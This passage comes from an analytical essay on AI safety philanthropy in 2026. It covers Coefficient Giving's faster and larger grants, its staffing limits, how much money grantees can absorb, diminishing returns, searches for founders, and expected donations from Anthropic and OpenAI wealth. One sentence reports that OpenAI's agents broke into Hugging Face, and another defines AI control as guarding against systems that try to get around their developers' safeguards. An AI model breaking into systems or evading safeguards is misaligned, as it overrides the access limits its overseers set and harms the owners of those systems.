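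Coefficient's biosecurity team also spent more than it had expected. It gave $65 million in 2025 and expected to direct over $100 million in 2026, according to its notice in *Open Thread 428* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By September it had given more than $150 million. The same person oversees both programs, and in the spring two of her colleagues led a project to speed up grantmaking, so both programs probably exceeded their forecasts for some of the same reasons.

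### What Coefficient changed

Each change affects a different part of the spending identity: the number of grants each grantmaker completes, the average grant size, or the supply of good projects.

Coefficient shortened investigations so that each grantmaker could complete more grants and applicants would wait less. Skipping a reference who takes two weeks to reply mostly helps the applicant, since it saves the grantmaker perhaps an hour. Writing three pages instead of ten may save both several days. Berger had mentioned shorter checks for lower-risk grants in March, but when Coefficient described the shorter investigations in September, it did not limit them to lower-risk grants.

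Requiring only one sign-off besides the investigator's saves applicants little time, because the old approval stage was already short. It probably helps Coefficient more, since managers are its scarcest staff, and it may spare grantmakers some of the explaining to executives that Hazell described.

Coefficient also removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its bar. Future Fund staff spent most of their debating time on borderline cases, which suggests that this change saves less labor than one might hope. But grantees receive money sooner when a clear-cut grant can be approved without a meeting.

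Coefficient's fastest example is a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who wanted to start an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas a typical investigation alone used to take one to three months. It has not published a new average, and the example it chose is probably faster than most.

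Some of the checking may come later. Tsimerman's institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451* (2026), from the same blog. At a total cost of $333,000 per mathematician, $10 million would support 30 of them for one year. Coefficient called the $10 million an initial grant, so it will probably have to consider a larger one soon. By then it will know much more about the institute, but if it refused, people who had left university posts would lose their jobs.

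The increase in grant size is easier to see. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. By September, most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it gave more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its grantmakers had also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more, for example to pay for computing.

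Part of the growth comes from longer grants. The Redwood grant covers two years and the Epoch grant three, so the $138 million they add to the 2026 total amounts to about $58 million a year. Coefficient's yearly funding for Epoch still rose to at least 2.6 times its previous level, because the new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years combined. A three-year grant also saves staff time, because the grantmaker investigates once instead of renewing the grant every year.

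To increase the supply of projects, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organizations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization at scale, with more for exceptional teams. The smaller first stage lets Coefficient decide quickly without risking the full amount. The project started in September, so it could not have contributed to the August total.

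### How much came from new staff

Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes, but it has not published how many joined or how many of them make AI grants. It had nearly 150 employees at the end of 2024 and added more in 2025, so 70 hires would increase its staff by less than 47 percent, even if nobody left. Those who left in 2025 included Cotra and two other long-serving AI strategists.

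The AI teams may have grown faster than the rest, since Berger called AI hiring urgent. Manifund put Coefficient's AI staff at 70 in August and about 75 later in the year, but both numbers are guesses, so the difference doesn't show that Coefficient hired five people. The table instead uses three possible staff growth rates to show how much more each worker would have had to grant for the total to reach $1 billion.

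| Growth in AI staff during 2026 | Giving per worker, compared with 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.3 times |
| 47% | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 1.4 times |

The staff would have had to grow by about 70 percent to account for even half of the increase, where "half" means that staff and giving per worker rose by the same factor. That seems unlikely given the hiring plan. The spring hiring round was also still under way in late May, so anyone hired in it had little time to work on the August grants. People hired in 2025 probably contributed more because they had had time to learn the job.

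Large grants account for much of the rest. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $298 million. If Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion in 2026, the other grants total about $702 million, twice the 2025 total. With 47 percent more staff, each worker would have handled 36 percent more money than in 2025 even without those three grants. Other large grants could explain that increase as easily as faster work could, and only a count of the year's grants would distinguish the two explanations.

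August was also an unusual month, so multiplying its $352 million total by 12 would not give a reliable estimate of what Coefficient's staff can now handle in a year. Coefficient doesn't give dates for the three grants, but if all three fell in August, they made up about 85 percent of that total.

### Shorter timelines and impatient donors

Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving faster on AI. First, the head of its AI and biosecurity work expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of the tools. Second, Coefficient expects a wave of new donors.

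Leaders' beliefs had already changed before spending rose. In his March letter, Berger wrote that he had at first doubted the importance of his colleagues' AI work, and that he was now struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. Yet the same letter contained the cautious forecast. Either timelines shortened much further between March and September, or the earlier change took months to affect procedures. The second is quite plausible, since Coefficient ran its project to speed up grantmaking that spring.

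The sooner a funder expects transformative AI, the less checking is worth the delay. Suppose a project does the same amount of good each month until transformative AI arrives and none afterward. A month's delay then loses 0.4 percent of the project's value if the funder expects transformative AI in 20 years, and 2.8 percent if it expects it in three. An extra month of checking that makes a grant 2 percent better on average is therefore worthwhile only if the funder expects transformative AI to be more than a little over four years away. Nobody knows how much a month of checking improves grants at Coefficient, but a funder whose timelines have shortened could reasonably cut its investigations even if it thinks they improve grants as much as before.

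A backlog of proposals is a reason to investigate each one less, even if transformative AI is 50 years away. If shorter investigations let a grantmaker complete 15 grants a year instead of 10, and each grant does 10 percent less good on average, the year's grants do 35 percent more good in total. This assumes there is enough money for the extra grants and enough projects of similar quality.

Open Philanthropy had less reason to make these changes in the late 2010s, when it was deliberately holding its giving steady. Quicker decisions would not have led to much more spending, and it could take the time to choose carefully. That defense is weaker from 2024 onward, when it wanted to expand and, by Hazell's account, left plausible proposals waiting. Some of its apparent shortage of grantmakers therefore came from how much work it asked each grantmaker to do, which it could have changed without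 hiring anyone.

However, an organization that has funded a field for ten years can decide faster than one that has just arrived. Quick decisions in 2026 relied partly on what funders had learned from earlier, slower ones. When Coefficient renewed Epoch's funding, it could draw on four years of experience with Epoch's work. In 2016 hardly any organization had that kind of record, and approving grants in 12 days would often have meant trusting strangers.

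The same donors also increased their giving to global health, so timeline beliefs are not the only explanation for the larger budget. In December 2025, GiveWell announced that Coefficient would set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July 2026, Coefficient raised this to $1 billion, more than twice the $397 million that GiveWell had directed from all donors in 2024. On November 30, Reid (2026) announced a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

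Reid, who leads Coefficient's global health work, writes that the increase comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz's long-standing wish to spend faster, and he doesn't mention AI timelines. He thinks spending faster makes sense because new donors are likely to arrive and because grantees need time to expand. Coefficient makes the same two points about preparing AI safety organizations. The expected donors owe much of their wealth to AI, so AI progress matters here too, but a funder could accept this reasoning without expecting transformative AI soon.

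The donors could have given much more. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures. He and his wife gave over $600 million in fiscal 2025, less than 3 percent of the combined total. They have said they want to give away most of their wealth as quickly as they can, but at a 5 percent return it would have grown by more than $1 billion that year, which is more than they gave.

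A larger budget doesn't guarantee faster spending. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient had funded 30 grants recommended by GiveWell that year, worth $373.4 million, or 37 percent of its $1 billion commitment for the year. Some large grants may have come in December, and GiveWell had only known about the full amount since July. Still, the contrast with AI suggests that the donors' wishes largely explain the size of the AI budget, and that shorter timelines help explain why Coefficient was willing to spend it so quickly. Timelines are probably not the only reason for the speed, because Coefficient says it has tried to speed up grantmaking in all its programs.

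Coefficient still calls staff time the main limit on its impact, even after such an increase. A funder with plenty of money and few staff can easily raise its total by choosing larger grants. Suppose a $500,000 grant and a $20 million grant each take 40 hours to investigate, and the smaller one does twice as much good per dollar. The larger one still does 20 times as much good per hour of staff time. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important ones. The staff shortage may therefore have had less effect on total funding than on small projects, which lost out to large ones.

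### Fewer checks and longer promises

Having one approver instead of two makes mistakes more likely, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a grantmaker overlooks a serious problem in one grant out of 20, and each approver has an even chance of noticing it. Out of 200 grants averaging $5 million, five flawed grants would get past one approver and two or three would get past two. The second approver would save about $12.5 million out of $1 billion, and probably less in practice, since both approvers read the same write-up. That is a small loss to accept for faster decisions if a bad grant only wastes money. The loss is much larger if the mistake concerns a $160 million grant or a project that does harm. Coefficient describes the new rule as applying to a typical grant, so very large or risky grants could still get more approvals.

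More grants per person may also mean shallower checks. As a recommender for SFF, Zvi worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb (Zvi, 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). Coefficient's grantmakers are full-time specialists and can know a subject much better, but they will face the same problem if the number of grants keeps growing faster than the staff.

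The large grants also concentrate the money, since Resolution, Redwood and Epoch would receive about 30 percent of a $1 billion total. Misjudging one of them would waste more than many small errors could, and their hiring plans will affect every other organization looking for the same people. In *The Flood*, Leicht sees a similar danger in American AI policy, where only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to take large donations, and warns that visibly giving so much to so few groups could provoke opponents and damage the whole issue. The argument concerns political spending by new donors, but it applies to any funder that finds it easiest to give more to the groups it knows.

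Much of the future funding for AI safety depends on the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to watch. Berger has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan notes that Redwood, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

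Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen, Manifund's founder, asked people with relevant knowledge how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to such a crash. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, only about 2 percent of their combined personal and foundation wealth, but it has probably grown, and a crash could also lower the value of other technology shares.

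Multi-year commitments would make a sudden loss harder to handle. Suppose a funder commits $1 billion every year and pays each commitment in three equal annual installments. After a few years, $667 million of each year's spending is due on earlier commitments. If the funder then has to cut its spending to $500 million, it can't pay its existing grants on schedule, let alone make new ones. Good Ventures, unlike the Future Fund, could cover such a gap from its assets, so its existing grantees are fairly safe. New applicants would suffer first, as they did in late 2022, when Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks.

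It is too early to know whether the 2026 grants were good. That year, Coefficient checked opportunities less, promised money for longer and favored larger organizations. These changes would have raised its total funding even if the opportunities had stayed the same. The total, which Coefficient treats as a rough sign that it is finding many exciting opportunities, has therefore become a worse measure of how many good projects it finds.

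### Other large funders with small teams

If staff numbers strictly limited giving, most funders would have similar amounts of money per staff member. The table uses the latest sums from Manifund's list and its August staff estimates, except that Coefficient's staff figure covers both editions. Schmidt Sciences is a science foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

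| Funder | Expected AI giving in 2026 | AI staff | Giving per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70–75 | $13–14 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 13 | $15 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| SFF | $64 million | 8 | $8 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |

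Most of these funders expect to give between $8 million and $15 million per worker, although they work in different ways. The estimates are very rough, so their agreement is less significant than it looks. In August, for example, Manifund had estimated that Longview would give $350 million for the year by doubling Longview's apparent giving in the first half.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure per worker is about nine times Coefficient's. It made no AI safety grants in 2025, so it can't have been relying on years of experience with its grantees. Its program on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and some of that money can go to large, established institutions that need less investigation. The foundation shows that two people can commit a great deal of money, but its record is too short to tell whether they can find many new AI safety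 projects.

Newer foundations are not necessarily much faster. Astralis Foundation, Hazell's new employer, ran a request for proposals with Macroscopic called *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Astralis offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour, and Astralis expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. Eight weeks is somewhat quicker than the three months Coefficient promises on its own open calls for similar sums. SFF's main rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, so using part-time evaluators reduces SFF's need for staff but doesn't save applicants much time.

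The British government's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, took longer to get started. The UK AI Security Institute announced it in summer 2025 and awarded the fund's first 60 grants in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had over £27 million available, about a thirtieth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

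OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million and left the choice of grants to the existing selection process. It said the money would let the fund support more already-vetted projects. The program therefore had good projects it lacked the money to fund, while Coefficient had money but too few staff to grant it. Because the program already had a selection process, donors could contribute without hiring grantmakers.

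Berger is skeptical that passing money to other funders saves much labor. He writes that the few large philanthropies that give far more per employee than Coefficient tend to do more regranting, and that moving grantmakers from one payroll to another isn't necessarily more efficient. His objection is fair when the second funder would have to hire people to spend the extra money, but much weaker when that funder has finished its investigations and run out of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2023.

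## Late 2026: how much money organizations can put to use

A larger grant does little good if the recipient can't find useful ways to spend it. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving wrote that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. Even if a funder hires enough staff of its own, its grantees may therefore still be short of staff.

### What slows a grantee's growth

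A shortage of experienced researchers for the founding teams of new organizations is one obstacle to spending money in the field, according to the June 2026 launch post of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend). Resolution admitted that it might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people.

A review of AI safety hiring from spring 2026 suggests why few people start AI safety organizations. In most fields leaders earn more money and status than other staff, but an AI safety founder often gains little more than a technical researcher does and takes a much bigger risk. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and found no solid data on how scarce founders were.

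An organization that wants to grow also needs people to run its hiring, contracts and finances. According to the same review, AI safety groups struggle to fill senior operations jobs because most candidates are either committed but junior or experienced but new to the subject. One such vacancy can delay several research hires.

Research mentors are scarce too. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 of them each needed two hours a week from a senior researcher, and each senior researcher could spare ten hours, the field would need 400 mentors. Many organizations avoid the problem by hiring only people who can work independently. Resolution, for example, doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentorship.

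American law limits how much lobbying ordinary charities can do. Another type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. A lobbying group may therefore be short of money it could use well while research charities have plenty.

Some organizations hold back from growing because they don't want to depend on one donor. In early 2025, when many organizations got about 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours called the field's reliance on it extreme. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the head of a wild animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. An organization with this concern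 might turn down a grant that would double its staff, even if it had good candidates, because it would have to dismiss the new hires if the donor left.

Others can't accept money from certain donors. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). It has declined donations to protect its impartiality. The amount of additional funding it can accept therefore depends partly on who offers it.

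### What money can buy without new staff

Buying computing power is the easiest way to spend more without hiring. An AI safety group can rent processors for experiments, or pay AI companies for models that write code, test ideas and attempt proofs. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research this way. It first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times as much if the automation worked.

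Paid AI labor still needs people to direct it. Resolution itself says that current models lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that they make some mistakes that are very hard to catch. If each of 20 researchers can usefully oversee $200,000 of computing a year, the group can use $4 million a year. Most of a $20 million annual budget would buy results that nobody has time to check, unless better tools let each researcher oversee five times as much.

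Higher pay also absorbs money quickly. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. A group that raises the yearly cost of each of its 40 employees from $200,000 to $300,000 spends an extra $4 million a year, enough to hire about 13 more people at the new rate. The raise is the better use of the money if it attracts or keeps people who contribute more than those 13 would, or if the group couldn't have found 13 good candidates. If it only draws staff from other safety groups, it mainly raises the field's costs, as Goolsbee found with government research spending.

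### How fast the field has grown

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022, or growth of about 40 percent a year. Abramovitch's figure of 1,400 for 2026 fits the trend, though a Coefficient grantmaker thought it was too low. Any count depends on how one treats academics, company employees and people who work on related problems.

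Even if both of McAleese's figures are too low, the growth rate of 40 percent a year may be roughly right. At that rate, the workforce would double in about two years, while Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Unless the extra money brings in people much faster than before, it has to go into higher pay, computing or spending in later years.

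Training programs can grow quickly. MATS went from five fellows to cohorts of about 100. By its own count, 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded organizations in the field, though some would have found such work without the program. Still, these figures are evidence that a program can expand a great deal and continue to produce people whom other organizations want.

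Some research groups now receive sums that would once have been large for the whole field. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI won over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* mainly relays claims against METR that Protos had not checked. It doubles the $71 million to $142 million a year, which is misleading because donors may have promised the money over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

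### Resolution, Redwood and Epoch

Coefficient's three large grants of 2026 went to organizations at different stages.

| | Resolution | Redwood Research | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Over $70 million | $68 million |
| Length | Not announced | Two years | Three years |
| Average per year | Unknown | Over $35 million | About $23 million |
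| Coefficient's earlier support | None, as the organization is new | Not given in the announcement | Under $34 million over four years |
| Planned growth | 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years | "Scale up" its work | Roughly triple its capacity |

Resolution is the hardest test because it had to build an organization and spend the money at the same time. However, its founders already had experience at Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors had helped start with $143,000, and on the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) alignment team. That team had run the Alignment Project, for which UK AISI reported £27 million. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is worth more than four times that amount.

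The grant's terms partly account for uncertainty about how fast Resolution can grow. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient can therefore see how the first hires go before it pays the rest. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for regrants to researchers outside Resolution.

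To illustrate how much hiring would be needed, suppose Resolution starts with 15 people, adds staff at a steady rate for two years, and spends $500,000 a year per person, including offices and administration. Suppose also that 15 percent of its staff leave each year and it replaces them.

| | Reach 40 staff | Reach 80 staff | Spend all $108 million on staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff after two years | 40 | 80 | About 200 |
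| Total hires | 33 | 79 | 218 |
| Hires per month | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Cost of staff over two years | $27.5 million | $47.5 million | $108 million |

If each hire takes 60 hours of the founders' time, reaching 80 staff would take about 17 percent of the seven founders' working hours over two years. Hiring enough staff to spend all $108 million would take almost half, leaving the founders little time for research. Resolution's own target is much more realistic, but it would leave at least $60 million of the guaranteed money for computing, regranting and later years. A third year with 80 staff would cost another $40 million. The grant is easier to use well if it lasts three years or more, or if automated research works.

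Coefficient is also Resolution's only funder at first, so both have an interest in Resolution growing as planned. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown that its methods work. Until then, Resolution's hiring could slow sharply if Coefficient withheld the conditional money.

Resolution announced the grant in early July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), so the grant was probably not part of the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August. Even if the Redwood and Epoch grants were both made in August, more than $200 million probably went to other grants that month. Coefficient had evidently found more than three organizations that it thought could use large sums.

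Redwood already had a record of research on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are trying to get around their developers' safeguards. At the same $500,000 per person, $35 million a year would pay for 70 people, or for 35 people with $17.5 million left for computing. Coefficient hasn't published how the money is divided between staff and computing. Stan's figure for Redwood is $36 million, about half of Coefficient's, and may refer to a single year or an earlier grant.

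A laboratory that studies how AI systems misbehave can use a lot of computing power, because it has to run them many times. Headcount alone will therefore be a poor measure of whether Redwood is using its grant well. It would be more informative to ask AI companies which of its methods they have adopted, and outside researchers which of its results they rely on.

Epoch's plans are the easiest to compare with its past. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, while Coefficient's yearly support rises to at least 2.6 times its previous level. These increases are reasonably close, so they give no sign that Epoch will pay far more for the same work. If Epoch triples over three years, it will grow by about 44 percent a year, which is close to McAleese's rate for the whole field and much less risky than tripling in the first year.

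Epoch is expanding its data and benchmark work and adding programs on the economics of AI. It can probably hire economists and data specialists who have never worked on AI safety, whereas Resolution competes for a small number of senior alignment researchers. Two organizations with the same budget can therefore differ greatly in how much additional money they could put to use.

None of the three grants has run long enough to show results. If Resolution misses its hiring target, that will be evidence that a shortage of people to hire limits its growth. If it meets the target by hiring from Redwood, METR and university groups, its figures will overstate how much the field has gained.

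### How quickly returns fall

In spring 2026 a writer on an AI safety forum estimated that the field's nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year. The writer thought good opportunities remained but were several times worse than the average one donors already funded. Doubling the spending, by the writer's estimate, would reduce the value of an extra dollar by roughly another half.

The writer gave two reasons. First, donors tend to fund the strongest people and organizations first, so later money goes to weaker ones. Second, even if everyone were equally able, the first 100 people in a field would take the most important problems, leaving less important ones for the 100 who joined after the first 900.

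A value that halves with each doubling is what Open Philanthropy's usual assumption of logarithmic returns implies. Under that assumption, the benefit of increasing yearly spending is:

**extra good = value of an extra dollar now × current spending × ln(new spending ÷ current spending)**

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the second billion dollars would do about 69 percent as much good as it would if marginal returns stayed at today's level. If an extra dollar now does a quarter as much good as the average dollar, the second billion would do about 17 percent as much good as the first. Spending it could still be worthwhile if the donor has no better use for the money.

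The next table compares this estimate with a hypothetical slower decline, in which the value of an extra dollar falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. The table sets the value of an extra dollar to 1 at $1 billion a year.

| Yearly spending | Value falls by half with each doubling | Value falls by 30 percent with each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $2 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 |
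| $4 billion | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $10 billion | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The two columns differ only moderately at $2 billion, but by a factor of three at $10 billion. A funder deciding whether to double its giving can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about the rate of decline than someone planning for tens of billions.

The forum estimate is a personal judgment, and its writer showed no data or calculation. Coefficient's technical team reported no such fall in returns when it roughly tripled its grants in 2025, but it started from a much smaller total. Returns could have stayed level as that total grew to $157 million and still fall quickly above $1 billion.

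Resolution's plans imply a slower decline, at least if automation works, because one organization could then use over $1 billion. Another forum commenter expected a faster decline for new groups. The commenter thought organizations usually have to start small, and that new lobbying and animal welfare groups seldom use millions of dollars well in their first couple of years. A tenfold increase in a single year would face that problem.

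Returns also depend on how quickly spending rises. If the supply of good projects grows by about 50 percent a year, as Berger estimated in early 2024, it will be 2.25 times as large after two years. Spending could double in that time without reducing the value of an extra dollar, assuming that this value depends on spending relative to the supply of projects. If spending instead rose tenfold, an extra dollar would be worth a little under a quarter as much as before.

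Returns also differ between donors. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last AI safety dollar, because Good Ventures is not well placed to fund them. Coefficient wants more donors to enter the field, so it has a reason to describe these opportunities favorably. But the claim is plausible, because Good Ventures can't or won't support many topics and kinds of political work. A new donor with fewer restrictions could still find good projects after Good Ventures had run out of them.

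The same forum writer suggested that donors might later buy huge amounts of AI labor for safety research, while AI systems were rapidly improving AI, which is a reason to save some money now. The writer was very uncertain whether donors could spend even $10 billion well this way, and concluded that donors should spend more now anyway, because the writer expected so much more money to arrive later.

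### Searching for founders

A funder that thinks its current grantees can't put much more money to use can try to create new grantees. In late 2025 Coefficient's AI governance team advertised for recruiters to find founders for projects that its grantmakers had designed. The gaps it listed included software to protect AI models from theft, better tracking of AI incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties. The team offered $5,000 for a successful referral to the recruiting job.

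With *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving has gone beyond a public call for founders. It set up a network of talent scouts, offered a bounty for successful founder referrals, increased its direct outreach, and arranged pitch days and workshops with other organizations. It wants "philanthropic founders," who have the drive of entrepreneurs but will build things that markets don't pay for. It particularly hopes to attract people at leading AI companies, who know the technology well but may have to give up valuable shares to leave.

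Searches like these take a lot of staff time per dollar granted. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $10 million grant in 40 hours, or $250,000 per hour. Suppose also that a founder search takes 300 hours and succeeds one time in four, so each new organization takes an average of 1,200 hours. If the organization starts with $2 million, the funder has moved less than $1,700 per hour.

If the organization then grows and receives another $60 million over four years, the figure rises to about $52,000 an hour, not counting the time spent on later grants. That is 30 times as high, but only about a fifth of the figure for the renewal. A funder that only wanted to spend money would therefore keep renewing grants. The case for founder searches is that existing grantees eventually can't use more funding, and that nobody may be doing some of the most useful work.

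Several funder-supported organizations have grown well. Open Philanthropy gave $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Apollo Research grew out of MATS. Catalyze Impact, a charity that helps people start AI safety organizations, introduced 11 new ones from a single program. They include Luthien, which builds AI control tools for companies, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. These launches are evidence that some people are willing to found organizations, but don't indicate how many will last.

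Failures are harder to find. Muehlhauser's team believed that its active grantmaking had gone very well, but did not publish a list of the searches that ended without a founder or the projects that closed. The spring 2026 review includes guesses, with no data behind them, that people start a few tens of AI safety organizations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much impact. A funder could help later grantmakers a lot by publishing the number of ideas it pursued, the hours it spent, and how many of the resulting organizations were still doing useful work after three years.

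The method also risks giving a founder somebody else's plan, which the founder may care less about and find it hard to tell the funder is wrong. Muehlhauser's team tried to allow for this by reshaping projects around the founder's strengths and views. Tailwind lets applicants bring their own ideas, so it should have less of this problem, but it had published no results by late November.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

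Searches for founders would matter much more if AI companies' wealth turned into donations. Estimates of this money have changed quickly, mainly because the companies' valuations have changed.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Transformer | $37.8 billion from Anthropic's founders | The company is worth $380 billion, and each of the seven founders owns about 1.8 percent and gives away 80 percent |
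| October | Sataua | Nearly $80 billion from the founders | Their shares are worth $99 billion at the latest private price |
| October | La Nación | Nearly $300 billion | Combines promises by Anthropic and Elon Musk with the OpenAI Foundation's assets |
| November | KSL | $112 billion from the founders | Anthropic's shares are worth their offer price |
| November | Canelakes | About $144 billion, without the founders | Shares are worth $87.64, and the company and its employees give what they have promised |

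Sataua wrote *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The founders' pledge stayed at 80 percent, but its estimated value had already doubled since March. By November it had tripled, and it could fall just as quickly.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the most recent figures. Anthropic offered its shares at $83 on November 18, and they closed at $87.64 on November 23. At that price, the 5 percent stake Anthropic has put into its new Public Benefit Fund was worth about $74 billion. Most of the remaining $70 billion in the last estimate would come from the company, which matches employees' pledged shares at up to three to one.

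Much of this money will not go to AI safety. According to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), Anthropic said the fund might address job losses from AI, make large gifts to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The fund won't pay for lobbying or political donations, so it won't ease one of the tightest limits on existing groups. Anthropic separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

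The employees' share is more likely to reach AI safety groups, since many employees know the field and some have ties to effective altruism. If 10 percent of the $70 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $700 million a year. If 30 percent went there over five years, it would add $4.2 billion a year, several times what the field's nonprofits now use. Both figures depend on guesses about how much employees will give and how quickly.

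The money will also take time to arrive. Most employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. One skeptic on a forum offered to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would give away less than $1 billion by June 2027.

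The OpenAI Foundation can already give money away. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna busca transformar* (2026), a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's valuation that spring. It has promised $25 billion without setting a deadline. Manifund reports that the foundation planned to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026. At that pace, it would take 25 years to fulfill the promise.

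Only part of this will go to AI safety. The foundation's other priorities include life sciences and local communities. In October it gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Some safety groups would refuse its money because they evaluate OpenAI's models or want to be free to criticize the company.

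Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Some charities are preparing before the money comes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. It found that many recipients would need phones, and secured investments in 2026 to increase the supply.

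An AI safety group can prepare in a similar way by hiring early. Suppose a group of 20 can grow by half each year without losing quality. If it gets the money to grow now, it will have 45 people in two years. At $500,000 a person, it could then use $22.5 million a year, compared with $10 million if it had stayed the same size. The early growth would cost about $11 million over the two years, and the group would also do more work in that time. If the group instead stayed at 20 until a donor offered money for 45 people in 2028, it would still need two years to reach that size.

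If no such donor arrives, the group must dismiss 25 people unless someone finds another $12.5 million a year. Much of the harm would fall on staff who left secure jobs, as it did after FTX collapsed. The risk is smaller when a grant lasts long enough for its recipient to see whether new donors appear. Redwood's grant should run until 2028 and Epoch's until 2029, well after most Anthropic employees can first sell or donate their shares.
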